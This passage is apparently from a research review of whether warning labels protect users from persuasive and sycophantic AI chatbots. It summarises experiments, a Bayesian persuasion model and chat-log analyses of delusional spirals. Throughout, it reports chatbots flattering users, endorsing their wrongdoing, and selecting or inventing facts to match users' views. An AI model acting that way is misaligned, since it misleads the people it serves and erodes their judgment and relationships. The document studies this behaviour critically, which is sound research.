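| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, policy issues | You are talking to an AI | No meaningful reduction |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, policy issues | The same, with its aim, position and instructions | Down by about half |

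In conversations, the notices that failed told people that they were talking to an AI or that an AI might be biased. Those that worked gave people a reason to think that this particular AI was working against them, either because it sided with the other party or because someone might have instructed it to change their minds. But the experiments also used different chatbots, topics and wording, which may explain some of the difference in results. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure combined the AI's purpose with other information, so their experiment can't show how much disclosing the purpose contributed on its own.

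Some of the measured resistance may come from participants giving the answers they think the researchers want. A participant who has just read that a chatbot will try to manipulate her can guess that a sensible person would not report a large change of mind. Orchinik and Rand's first experiment partly guards against this because it measured influence using a decision about where to donate $100 as well as four questions about attitudes. The warning reduced persuasion in that experiment too.

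If purpose is what matters, the finding will be hard to use in many high-stakes settings. A system that misses small tumours has no secret instructions to disclose, and a hiring tool may mark down gaps in employment because of its training data, without anyone intending it. The makers of such systems cannot truthfully warn users that the AI is trying to change their minds. They can only describe an accidental bias, which is closer to the kind of notice that had no effect in the economics experiment.

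### Why writing may be harder to protect

The autocomplete warning may have failed because it was vague, but the task could also have contributed. A user in an argument knows what the other side is claiming and can look for flaws in it, whereas someone who accepts a suggested sentence about the death penalty has made the claim part of her own essay. A warning about the AI gives her a reason to doubt the tool, but she may not think to doubt her own writing.

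Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not show which psychological process was responsible, but suggested several possibilities. People may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have written, to avoid the discomfort of inconsistency. They may infer their opinion from their own writing, as they would a stranger's. Or the AI's arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. A warning about the tool would not obviously stop any of these. The last is the easiest to reconcile with the shift among people who accepted no suggestions, since they had still read the arguments, perhaps several times.

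The participants in the economics experiment had also just chosen between two statements and rated how strongly they agreed, so they had a position to defend when ChatGPT argued against it. In the first essay experiment, the researchers did not ask for the writers' opinions beforehand, and in the second they asked weeks earlier. A person who starts an essay without a settled view may form one from the AI's suggestions, and then she has no independent view to correct towards.

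In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a chatbot to consult, without telling them that it might have a liberal or conservative slant. In one task, participants asked it about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money among four services, and could revise their first plan after hearing the chatbot's comments. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot moved an average of 5.7% of the budget away from education and added 5.5% to services for veterans. Republicans who consulted the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6% and gave 5.0% more to education.

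About 54% of the people who had a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, and the researchers found no sign that they were less influenced than those who did not. This comparison is weak because no one assigned people to notice the bias or miss it, and the groups were small enough to hide a real difference. People who said they knew more about AI than most were somewhat less influenced on a few of the measures, but this finding is equally tentative.

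A plausible reason why recognizing the slant might not have helped is that the slanted and neutral chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques but drew attention to different things. The conservative one talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about equity and vulnerable residents. A mayor who suspects a slant can distrust a false claim, but safety and veterans do matter, and even if she knows the chatbot is conservative, she still doesn't know what it left out or how many dollars to move back.

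*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports that people who read a summary slanted towards the benefits or harms of something gave opinions, intentions and policy views closer to the summary than people who saw no summary. Opinions shifted more when the summary was at the top of the page. A reader who wants a quick answer is not expecting an argument, so she has little reason to prepare objections.

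No experiment described here gave the same warning to people who argued with an AI and people who wrote with one, so it is not yet clear how much of the contrast comes from the task and how much from the wording. A fair test would show people using autocomplete a warning that works in conversation, one that states the AI's aim and which side it is on. Williams-Ceci has suggested putting the warning next to the suggestions as they appear. But timing alone can't explain why the autocomplete warning failed, because Orchinik and Rand's participants also read their warning before they started.

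### When the slanted AI is right

ChatGPT was defending the consensus in academic economics, so by that field's standards DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings harmed the people who read them. The strong warning kept about 12 in every 100 people with a mistaken belief from giving it up completely. An economist who disagrees with the consensus on trade or rent control would not count some of these cases as harm.

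The warnings did not have to be accurate to work. Republicans and Democrats used the same chatbot, but Republicans read that it leaned left and Democrats read that it leaned right. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite research which finds that language models tend to lean left on American politics, so the Republicans' version was probably closer to the truth. Yet the effect appeared larger among Democrats, though the difference could be due to chance. The statements about Altman were all true, but the researchers could make him look like a partisan of either side by choosing which of his donations to mention.

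Politicians and commentators can do the same outside the laboratory. DiGiuseppe and Robison point to Donald Trump's frequent claim that AI is "woke". In their control group, Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. If such accusations weaken an AI's influence whether or not the AI is right, they could make its corrections less effective among the people who most need them.

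The other conversation experiments mostly concern questions without a correct answer, such as whether murderers should face the death penalty, so they cannot show whether warned users judged better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had instructions to rely on facts and evidence, so some participants who resisted it may have been resisting good arguments. Orchinik and Rand recognise the problem and call for research on making people more discerning rather than generally more sceptical.

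That research would have to vary both whether users see a warning and whether the AI is right. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment used only an AI that was right.

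## Warnings that an AI is sycophantic

In the political experiments where warnings worked, the chatbot argued against the user's view. A participant in Orchinik and Rand's study who heeded the warning only had to keep her existing opinion. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with its users, so they can resist its influence only by doubting a view they already hold and would probably like to be true. Wariness that helps people resist opposing arguments may therefore do little to protect them from sycophancy.

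### What agreement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading language models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the test questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of 2,000 posts selected because the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) gives the example of someone who left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

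Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested the effect of such replies. In two, people imagined being the person in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their actions. Participants rated how right they had been, and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

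| Difference between the endorsing and the critical AI, on seven-point scales | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a human or AI named as the source | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own dispute, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller in people's own disputes, perhaps because they already had a settled view of what had happened. Cheng and colleagues also found that half of the participants who had received an endorsing reply apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with three-quarters of those who had received a critical reply.

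In the second experiment, an AI wrote every reply, but some participants were told that a person had written theirs. Those told that it came from an AI trusted the source less, rated the reply lower and were less inclined to ask again. But the stated source made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends, and sycophancy affected both groups to a similar extent. This again shows a gap between perception and influence, though the label gave people little reason to correct for bias. An AI adviser won't necessarily take the user's side, and many people expect a machine to be more objective than a friend.

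These experiments may also overstate the harm of sycophancy because they compared an AI that endorsed participants with one that criticised them. The differences in the table therefore combine the harm of flattery with the benefit of criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as agreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared an affirming AI with a neutral one, which presented several perspectives without taking a side. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the paper found that conversations with sycophantic AI lowered people's satisfaction with their real social interactions.

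### Why users fail to notice

Users might need a label because they may not be able to tell when a chatbot is humouring them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants often described the endorsing AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?* reports that they rated it as objective as the critical one, perhaps partly because of its wording. The endorsing AI rarely told people outright that they were right, but supported them indirectly in neutral, academic language.

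Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior researcher, said in a statement quoted by HealthDay that users know models flatter them but don't know that the flattery makes them more self-centred and more morally dogmatic. If he is right, many users would learn nothing new from a notice that a chatbot tends to agree with people, as with the "you are talking to an AI" label in the political experiments. They might still fail to recognise the agreement in their own conversation.

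In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students new to machine learning to repair two faulty models, each with four planted errors. For one model, the students could consult a sycophantic chatbot that supported their mistaken ideas about what was wrong, and for the other, a chatbot that corrected those ideas. With the sycophantic chatbot, they corrected fewer of their misconceptions, relied more often on unhelpful advice and did significantly worse at the task. Yet they rated the two chatbots equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference.

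The chatbots' design helps explain this. Bo and colleagues built them to differ only when a student's idea was wrong. A student could therefore detect the sycophantic chatbot's bias only if she already knew her idea was wrong, in which case she would hardly have needed its help. This makes sycophancy harder to spot than a fixed slant, which a user might recognise from topics she knows well. However, the sample was very small, and the chatbot endorsed mistakes more consistently than an ordinary product would, because a second model identified the students' misconceptions for it.

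### Advice from an ordinary chatbot

The best evidence on whether sycophantic advice is worse than no advice is fairly reassuring. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or dividing a sum with a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger a little or a lot. They then made the decision alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

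The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Yet it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, when agreement alone should have pushed them further apart. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the results, 82% expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

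Participants' choices converged less with the more sycophantic chatbot than with the ordinary one, but they ended up no further apart than the choices of people who decided alone. Sycophancy therefore pushed participants towards their first leaning. The information in the advice pushed the other way and usually had a stronger effect, probably because even a flattering answer can mention a fact or objection the user had missed.

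These results are compatible with Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Both teams report that their main sycophantic chatbot was about as sycophantic as widely used products, but one team compared it with a critical AI and the other with no AI. Ordinary chatbot advice could easily be better than no advice and worse than honest criticism. The topics also differ. An investor can learn something new from a flattering chatbot, but when a man asks whether he was right to shout at his brother, the chatbot has only his account of what happened. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, but none of their tasks was about a participant's own past behaviour.

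Participants also became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, even in tasks that depended on personal preferences. Conlon and Schwardmann take this as a sign that people found the advice informative. The rise in confidence is weaker evidence than the gain in accuracy, since people can become more confident without reasoning better. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, report a trade-off in moral reasoning with AI, where people gained confidence but lost competence.

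The results of the two experiments appear to conflict about what people want. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the sycophantic AI, while Conlon and Schwardmann's found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain (2026) offer a way to reconcile these results in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy topics with an ordinary chatbot, one of two sycophantic versions, or a version instructed to put accuracy before agreement. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they did not rate either sycophantic version above the ordinary one. They seem to have disliked being contradicted more than they enjoyed extra flattery.

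In separate tests, Naveed and Fain repeatedly questioned the chatbots' answers to see whether they would give in. Under this pressure, the accurate version answered correctly 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the most sycophantic one 9%. But users of the accurate version considered it less trustworthy than the ordinary one. Someone who responds to a warning by judging for herself whether a chatbot seems reliable could therefore trust a less accurate one.

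### Three labels on an agreeing chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment on warning labels reused the live conversation format from Cheng and colleagues' study. Each participant spent eight turns discussing a real conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the participant's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable. The conditions differed only in the banner that stayed above the chat throughout.

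One group saw no banner, and another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third group read that the chatbot was an AI, along with the warning "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth group read the same warning and a further sentence stating that this behavior had been shown to harm people's social relationships and well-being.

Ibrahim and colleagues detected no effect from the first banner. The table gives the effects of the other two in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for the measures of influence. These effects are small. The largest difference, 0.18, means that about 57% of the people without a label trusted the chatbot more than the average person with one.

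| Difference from having no label | Warning of sycophancy | Warning of sycophancy and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's integrity | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in the AI's ability | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

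All the effects on trust, objectivity and future use were statistically significant, but none of the effects on rightness or repair were. Adding the sentence about harm lowered people's ratings of the quality of the AI's responses but had no other benefit.

Another study appears to support this. Marvel and Ju (2026), as cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, found that warning labels did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions.

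### How much the null result rules out

A non-significant result may mean that a label has no effect, or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore decided in advance to treat a label as having no meaningful effect on rightness or repair only if the confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more.

Most of the paper's comparisons fail this test. For the sycophancy warning, the intervals allow an improvement of up to 0.19 in how right people felt and 0.17 in their willingness to repair the conflict. These limits are 0.20 and 0.09 for the warning with the added sentence, and 0.15 and 0.14 for the plain AI banner. Only two of the six results fall clearly below the threshold, and both concern repair. The claim in the paper's abstract that the warning "does not reliably reduce" the AI's influence is suitably cautious. The introduction's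 claim that no label meaningfully reduced people's belief that they were in the right goes further than the data.

The intervals are more informative about harm. At worst, the two sycophancy warnings made people feel more in the right by 0.03 standard deviations, so there is little reason to fear that they backfired on that measure. The warnings could have reduced people's willingness to repair the conflict by slightly more.

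The gap between perception and influence is also less clear than the significance tests suggest. The longer warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was significant, and the feeling of being in the right by almost as much, 0.09, which was not. An experiment would need about 2,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.08, and this one had about 650.

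Whether an effect of 0.08 is worthwhile depends on how much harm there was to undo. Everyone in the label experiment used a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment didn't measure that harm. Cheng and colleagues' live conversations provide a rough estimate, because they used the same format and the same questions about rightness and repair. If their 800 participants were split evenly between the two chatbots, the published margins of error imply the effects in the second column below.

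| Outcome | Effect of sycophancy, estimated from Cheng and colleagues | Effect of the sycophancy warning | Share of the effect undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +0.27 | −0.18 | 66% |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +0.30 | −0.11 | 36% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.31 | −0.15 | 49% |
| Feeling in the right | +0.63 | −0.08 | 13% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −0.26 | +0.06 | 23% |

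On these estimates, the warning undid between a third and two-thirds of the extra trust and loyalty that sycophancy produced, but only about an eighth of its effect on how right people felt. This supports the claim that the warning changed how people saw the AI more than it reduced the AI's influence on them, at least on how right they felt. The evidence on willingness to repair is too imprecise to say much, since the warning could have undone anywhere from none to about two-thirds of the effect.

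The threshold for a meaningful effect, an improvement of 0.15, was high. It equals about a quarter of the harm to people's sense of being in the right, but more than half of the harm to their willingness to make amends. A label that undid half of the harm to people's willingness to make amends would therefore have counted as having no meaningful effect.

The calculation is crude because it combines two groups of participants and measures the harm against a critical chatbot. If the harm were measured against a neutral chatbot, it would probably be smaller, and the banner would probably undo a larger share of it. A banner costs almost nothing, so it would be worth adding even if it undid only an eighth of the harm, as long as nobody treated it as a substitute for fixing the chatbot.

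### Why distrust may not be enough

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why a label could change what people think of a chatbot without changing the chatbot's effect on them. One is that the influence may come from feeling understood. Neither sycophancy warning significantly changed participants' ratings of how understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for the chatbot had made them feel. A label might change a user's considered opinion of the chatbot but not these feelings, as happened with the department store's flattering leaflet.

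The only evidence for this is that the feelings and the influence both stayed much the same, which doesn't show that one causes the other. Cheng and colleagues also found that a warm, human-like style had no more effect than a neutral, machine-like one on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. If feeling understood is responsible for the influence, that feeling must come mostly from the endorsement itself rather than from a friendly tone.

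The content of the advice offers a simpler explanation. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. A user who discounts the chatbot's verdict because of the label has still heard only her own side of the story, and the label doesn't tell her what her sister might have been thinking. This explanation would also fit Conlon and Schwardmann's results, in which people moved away from their first leaning when a sycophantic chatbot gave them something new to consider.

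People may also believe the warning but think it applies to others, as they do with the bias blind spot. Ibrahim and colleagues call this the third-person effect. The wording may have encouraged it. The longer banner mentioned harm to "people's" relationships, which a reader can easily take to mean other people's. Both sycophancy warnings said that the chatbot might agree with users "even when you are wrong", but someone who is sure she was right can accept this and still think the chatbot agreed with her because she had a good case.

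False reassurance is the least convincing of the explanations. A label might make users feel that they understand the chatbot, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which that feeling made people rely more on AI advice. If this effect had been strong, people who saw labels should have been more influenced than those who didn't, but most of the estimates point slightly the other way. False reassurance could have cancelled out part of a benefit, but the results can be explained without it. Labels may be more likely to falsely reassure a company or legislator than users, since either could see the fall in trust and conclude that the label had protected people.

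*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with AI, found that people's ratings of how persuasive the AI was did not follow the same pattern as the measured changes in their opinions. A company that asked users whether its chatbot had swayed them could therefore get a misleading answer, whether or not it had warned them that the chatbot was sycophantic.

The labels' most useful effect might be that they made people less interested in using the chatbot again. Sycophancy probably does more harm to someone who consults a chatbot every evening than to someone who tries it once. If a label led people to ask a friend instead, it could reduce the harm over several months, even if each conversation with the chatbot remained just as influential. But the experiment measured only what people said they would do after one conversation, and many chatbot users return out of habit. A longer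 trial would need to record how often they come back.

Such a trial could also test a more specific label. The political warnings that worked told people that an AI might have instructions to persuade them, or that it was on the opposing political side. Ibrahim and colleagues' banners said only that the chatbot "may" agree, although the researchers had instructed it to consider every participant's actions justified. A banner disclosing this instruction would give the user a reason to ignore the chatbot's verdict on her own actions, because she would know that it would have approved of whatever she had done. In most commercial chatbots, however, sycophancy is a side effect of training, so a banner would have no such instruction to disclose.

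Even a very specific label might not fully solve the problem. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead someone who reasons perfectly.

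## Why a fully informed user can still be misled

A label can fail because people ignore it, doubt it or don't know how to apply it. An ideally rational user would have none of these problems, so theorists use her to test whether knowing about a bias is enough, in principle, to protect a user from it. She follows Bayes' rule, so evidence that is twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false doubles the odds she gives that claim. Economists showed before today's chatbots existed that someone with a stake in her decision can influence her even if she knows exactly what he is doing.

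### A prosecutor and a judge who knows his methods

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to decide every case correctly. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

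Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. With a perfect investigation, she would convict the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones.

| Of 100 defendants | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
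| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

When the result points to guilt, the defendant is one of 60 people, half of them guilty. The judge is indifferent between the verdicts, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume she convicts. (If she needed slightly more than an even chance, the prosecutor could clear one or two more innocent people and still get nearly as many convictions.) She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, though she knows only 30% are guilty.

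The judge's beliefs are accurate throughout. She thinks each person she convicts has an even chance of being innocent, and half of them are. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of possible beliefs "Bayes plausible" if their average equals the belief she started with. She ends up 50% sure of guilt in 60 cases and 0% sure in 40, which averages to her initial 30%. The prosecutor can't change that average, but he can choose how her beliefs are spread around it, and he puts as many as possible at 50%, where she will convict.

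This works because her decision is all-or-nothing. If she set a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, the average fine would be the same no matter how the investigation was conducted. Decisions about bail or a biopsy are more like her verdict than the fine.

With the investigation, the judge decides 70 cases in 100 correctly, the same number as if she had no investigation and acquitted everyone. A better investigation would have let her do much better. She would also be harder to exploit if she demanded more certainty. If she convicted only when she was at least 99% sure, no investigation could produce more than about 30.3 convictions per 100 defendants, because at least 99% of the people she convicted would have to be guilty.

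### The chatbot that agrees with the last thing said

Chandra and colleagues compare their result on sycophancy with the prosecutor's. They wanted to explain delusional spiralling, in which long conversations with a chatbot leave people confident of outlandish beliefs. One of their examples is Eugene Torres, an accountant who started using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 such cases.

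In the model, a user wants to know whether vaccines are safe. They are, but she starts with no opinion either way. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

1. The user states a view, chosen at random in line with her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The bot privately draws two facts, which might be the day's headlines. Each fact favours safety with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous.
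3. With probability π, the bot replies sycophantically, with whatever claim best supports the view she has just stated, even if it has to invent one. Otherwise, it picks one of its two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user revises her belief in the light of the reply.

If a user talking with a chatbot becomes certain that vaccines are dangerous, it is because her statements influenced its replies and its replies influenced her next statements. The chatbot has no goal of convincing her of anything in particular.

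Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π, from 0 to 1. They counted the conversations in which the user became at least 99% sure of the false view at some point. The first version of the user is naive. She reasons perfectly but assumes that every reply is impartial. A reply that favours danger therefore multiplies her odds on danger by 1.5, and one that favours safety divides them by 1.5. She reaches 99% certainty once one side has twelve more replies than the other.

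Naive users almost never became certain of the false view when the bot was impartial. They did so significantly more often even when the bot flattered them only 10% of the time (π = 0.1), and half of them did when it always flattered them (π = 1). A bot that always flatters gives no information about vaccines, so users tend to become certain of whichever view they happen to state early on.

When π = 0.5, for example, the next reply to an undecided user has a 55% chance of favouring safety, the true answer. One misleading reply lowers her belief in safety to 40%, where the next reply is equally likely to favour either side. A second lowers it to 31%, after which the next reply is more likely to move her further from the truth than back towards it.

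The same reasoning gives the chance that a naive user ever becomes 99% sure of the false view in a conversation of unlimited length. The figures in this table are calculated from the model's rules, not published results, and some would be lower over 100 rounds.

| Share of sycophantic replies (π) | Bot may invent facts | Bot reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Half | 31% | 6% |
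| All | 50% | 15% |

A bot that made random claims half the time, regardless of the user's view, would mislead about 9% of naive users, compared with 31% for the flattering one. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, sycophantic fabrications also produced more false certainty than random ones at every level of π above zero. Random errors tend to cancel out over a long conversation, whereas flattery adds to whatever error the user has already made.

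The realistic value of π is unclear. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues for a rough range of 50 to 70% across leading models. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports from the same study that models abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases.

### How the informed user reasons

The second version of the user knows how the bot chooses its replies but not how often it flatters (π). She starts by considering every value of π from 0 to 1 equally likely, then infers π and the truth about vaccines together from the same replies.

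The user learns less from agreement than from disagreement. Suppose she thinks that half the bot's replies are sycophantic, and she tells it that vaccines are dangerous. If the bot agrees, her odds that they are dangerous rise by a factor of only 8/7, because a sycophantic reply would agree whether or not she was right. If it disagrees, her odds that they are safe rise by the full factor of 1.5, because a sycophantic reply would never contradict her.

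This protects her when the bot always agrees with her. If both users say twelve times that vaccines are dangerous and the bot agrees every time, the naive user becomes more than 99% sure, while the informed user reaches only 60%. These figures are also calculated from the model's rules. Further agreement would not make the informed user any surer, because each agreement also makes her more suspicious of the bot. A bot that may invent facts can make her certain only if it sometimes contradicts her, because the contradictions lead her to believe that some of its replies are honest.

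This helps explain Chandra and colleagues' results for the informed user. She became falsely certain much less often than the naive user at every value of π, but for π between 0.1 and 0.5 she still did so significantly more often than with an impartial bot. She was most at risk from a bot that was honest often enough to earn some trust. From 0.6 upwards, the rate declined because she quickly detected the flattery and largely ignored the replies.

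With a very sycophantic bot, the informed user avoids a false belief but also learns almost nothing about vaccines. On average, her belief stays close to the 50% at which it began. If the bot had a fixed bias of known size, she could subtract it, but she can't correct an invented fact that way.

### Why true facts are harder to see through

Developers can make a chatbot invent fewer facts by having it look up and cite documents. Chandra and colleagues modelled this as a bot that reports only true facts but, when it is being sycophantic, picks whichever of its two facts better suits the user. This bot was considerably safer for naive users than one that could invent facts. Informed users still did better than naive ones, but they were more vulnerable to this bot than to the one that could invent facts. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selecting among true facts is harder to detect statistically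 than inventing false ones.

The model's probabilities show how faint the signs of flattery can be. A bot that always flatters and can invent facts agrees with the user every time, which soon looks suspicious. If it is limited to true facts, it can agree with a user who wrongly believes there is a danger only when at least one of its two facts points to danger, which happens 64% of the time. An impartial bot agrees 60% of the time with a user who is right. A mistaken user talking to the truthful flatterer therefore has almost the same experience as a correct user talking to an impartial bot.

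The user could tell a flattering bot from an honest one by arguing against her own view for a while. The flattering bot would switch sides and agree with her 84% of the time, while the honest bot would keep favouring whichever view the evidence supports. But she states views in line with her beliefs, so the more certain she becomes, the less often she argues the other side.

Selected facts also persuade an informed user because they are real evidence. After twelve agreements in a row, she would be about 97% sure if the bot couldn't invent facts, compared with 60% if it could. That confidence is reasonable, since such a run is far less likely if she is wrong. But some users who are wrong will still see one, and because they know that every fact was true, they have less reason to doubt it.

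### A limit on false certainty

Chandra and colleagues describe informing users as valuable but not a complete solution. Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, helps show how much of the problem could remain. Applying it to their model is a calculation that does not appear in their paper. The calculation assumes that the user is right about how bots choose their replies and that the bots she might meet are spread evenly over the values of π, as she expects.

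Suppose that vaccines are safe, and consider every possible conversation that ends at the moment the user first becomes 99% sure that they are dangerous. She started with even odds and now has odds of at least 99 to 1. By Bayes' rule, each of these conversations must be at least 99 times as likely in a world where vaccines are dangerous as in the real one. No two of them can happen at once, so their probabilities in the dangerous world add up to at most 1. In the real world, they add up to at most 1/99:

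P(false certainty | safe) ≤ (1/99) × P(same conversations | dangerous) ≤ 1/99.

The informed user therefore reaches false certainty in at most about 1% of conversations, on average across all the bots. Her odds on the false view form a martingale, meaning that their expected next value equals their present value, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that they ever grow 99-fold. This limit applies to both the inventing and the factual bot, however long the conversation lasts.

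The simulations by Chandra and colleagues roughly meet these assumptions, but Chandra and colleagues report a separate rate for each value of π, whereas the limit applies to the average. The rate can exceed 1% for a moderately sycophantic bot if it is lower for others. This is consistent with the published results for the inventing bot, in which the rate rises and then falls. For comparison, the calculation above shows about 31% of naive users being misled at π = 0.5 and half at π = 1. An impartial bot would mislead nearly 0.8% of naive users by chance alone.

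In this model, perfect use of a warning removes most of the danger. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining increases are small in some cases, but argue that they still matter. They quote OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. The point about scale is fair, but people who are 99% sure should be wrong about one time in a hundred, so some of those million would have been wrong after talking to an impartial bot too.

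The 1% limit depends on its assumptions. If every real bot had a π between 0.5 and 0.7, a fifth of the range the user considers possible, the limit on their average rate would be five times as high, or about 5%. The limit is also higher for a user who starts with a false hunch. If she is already 90% sure that vaccines are dangerous, her starting odds are 9 to 1, and the limit rises to 9/99, or about 9%. If she is wrong about how the bot chooses its replies, there may be no useful limit.

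The Decoder's headline, *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, overstates the results, since the evidence comes from simulations and most informed users in them are not misled. The article itself includes the caveats that the model reduces complex beliefs to a yes-or-no question and that real users are likely to behave very differently.

### From the ideal user to a real one

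Warnings appear to work far better in the model than in experiments, where a label undid perhaps an eighth of sycophancy's effect on how right people felt. The two outcomes are not directly comparable, but the model's informed user also has much more information than a label provides. She knows the bot's exact rule for choosing replies and how often facts favour each side if vaccines are safe and if they are dangerous, and she remembers every reply and what she said just before it. A person who reads "this chatbot may agree with you" learns only roughly how the bot chooses its replies.

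The informed user is also suspicious from the first message. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, came to suspect only later that their chatbots were flattering them, and both continued to spiral, according to Chandra and colleagues. An ideal user who learned late about sycophancy would reconsider everything the chatbot had already told her. After twelve agreeing replies, her confidence would fall from over 99% back to 60%. Someone who discounted only the replies after the warning would stay above 99%, and few people could recall an earlier conversation well enough to reassess it.

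Chandra and colleagues treat the ideal user as an upper limit on how well people can resist a sycophantic chatbot. This limit applies only to people who take the chatbot seriously and have no other source of information. A stubborn person who ignores the chatbot will not spiral, but will not learn anything from it either. Most people can also ask a doctor or look up a study, options that their model omits.

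The model's central assumption, that user and chatbot reinforce each other, has some support from real conversations. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. They had another language model label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy. This percentage is not an estimate of π, because a reply can contain a marker such as praise without having been chosen to support a belief. If π were that high, an informed user in Chandra and colleagues' model would soon recognise that the bot was sycophantic.

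*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) reports a statistical analysis of such conversations. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages, and the users did in 15.3% of theirs. A model in which each side influenced the other fitted the messages significantly better than one that left out the chatbot's influence on the user. A feedback loop would produce this result, but with so many messages even a weak influence would be statistically significant. The logs also came from people who had already been harmed, so they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary conversations take this course.

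### Examples that fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths analysed a simpler case, in which the user doesn't know that the chatbot chooses its examples to fit her hypothesis. They compared two chatbots. One draws examples from the world as it is, and a rational user who sees enough of them will settle on the hypothesis closest to the truth. The other draws examples from the world as it would be if the user's hypothesis were correct. She treats these examples as independent evidence, although the chatbot produced them by assuming the hypothesis she was trying to test.

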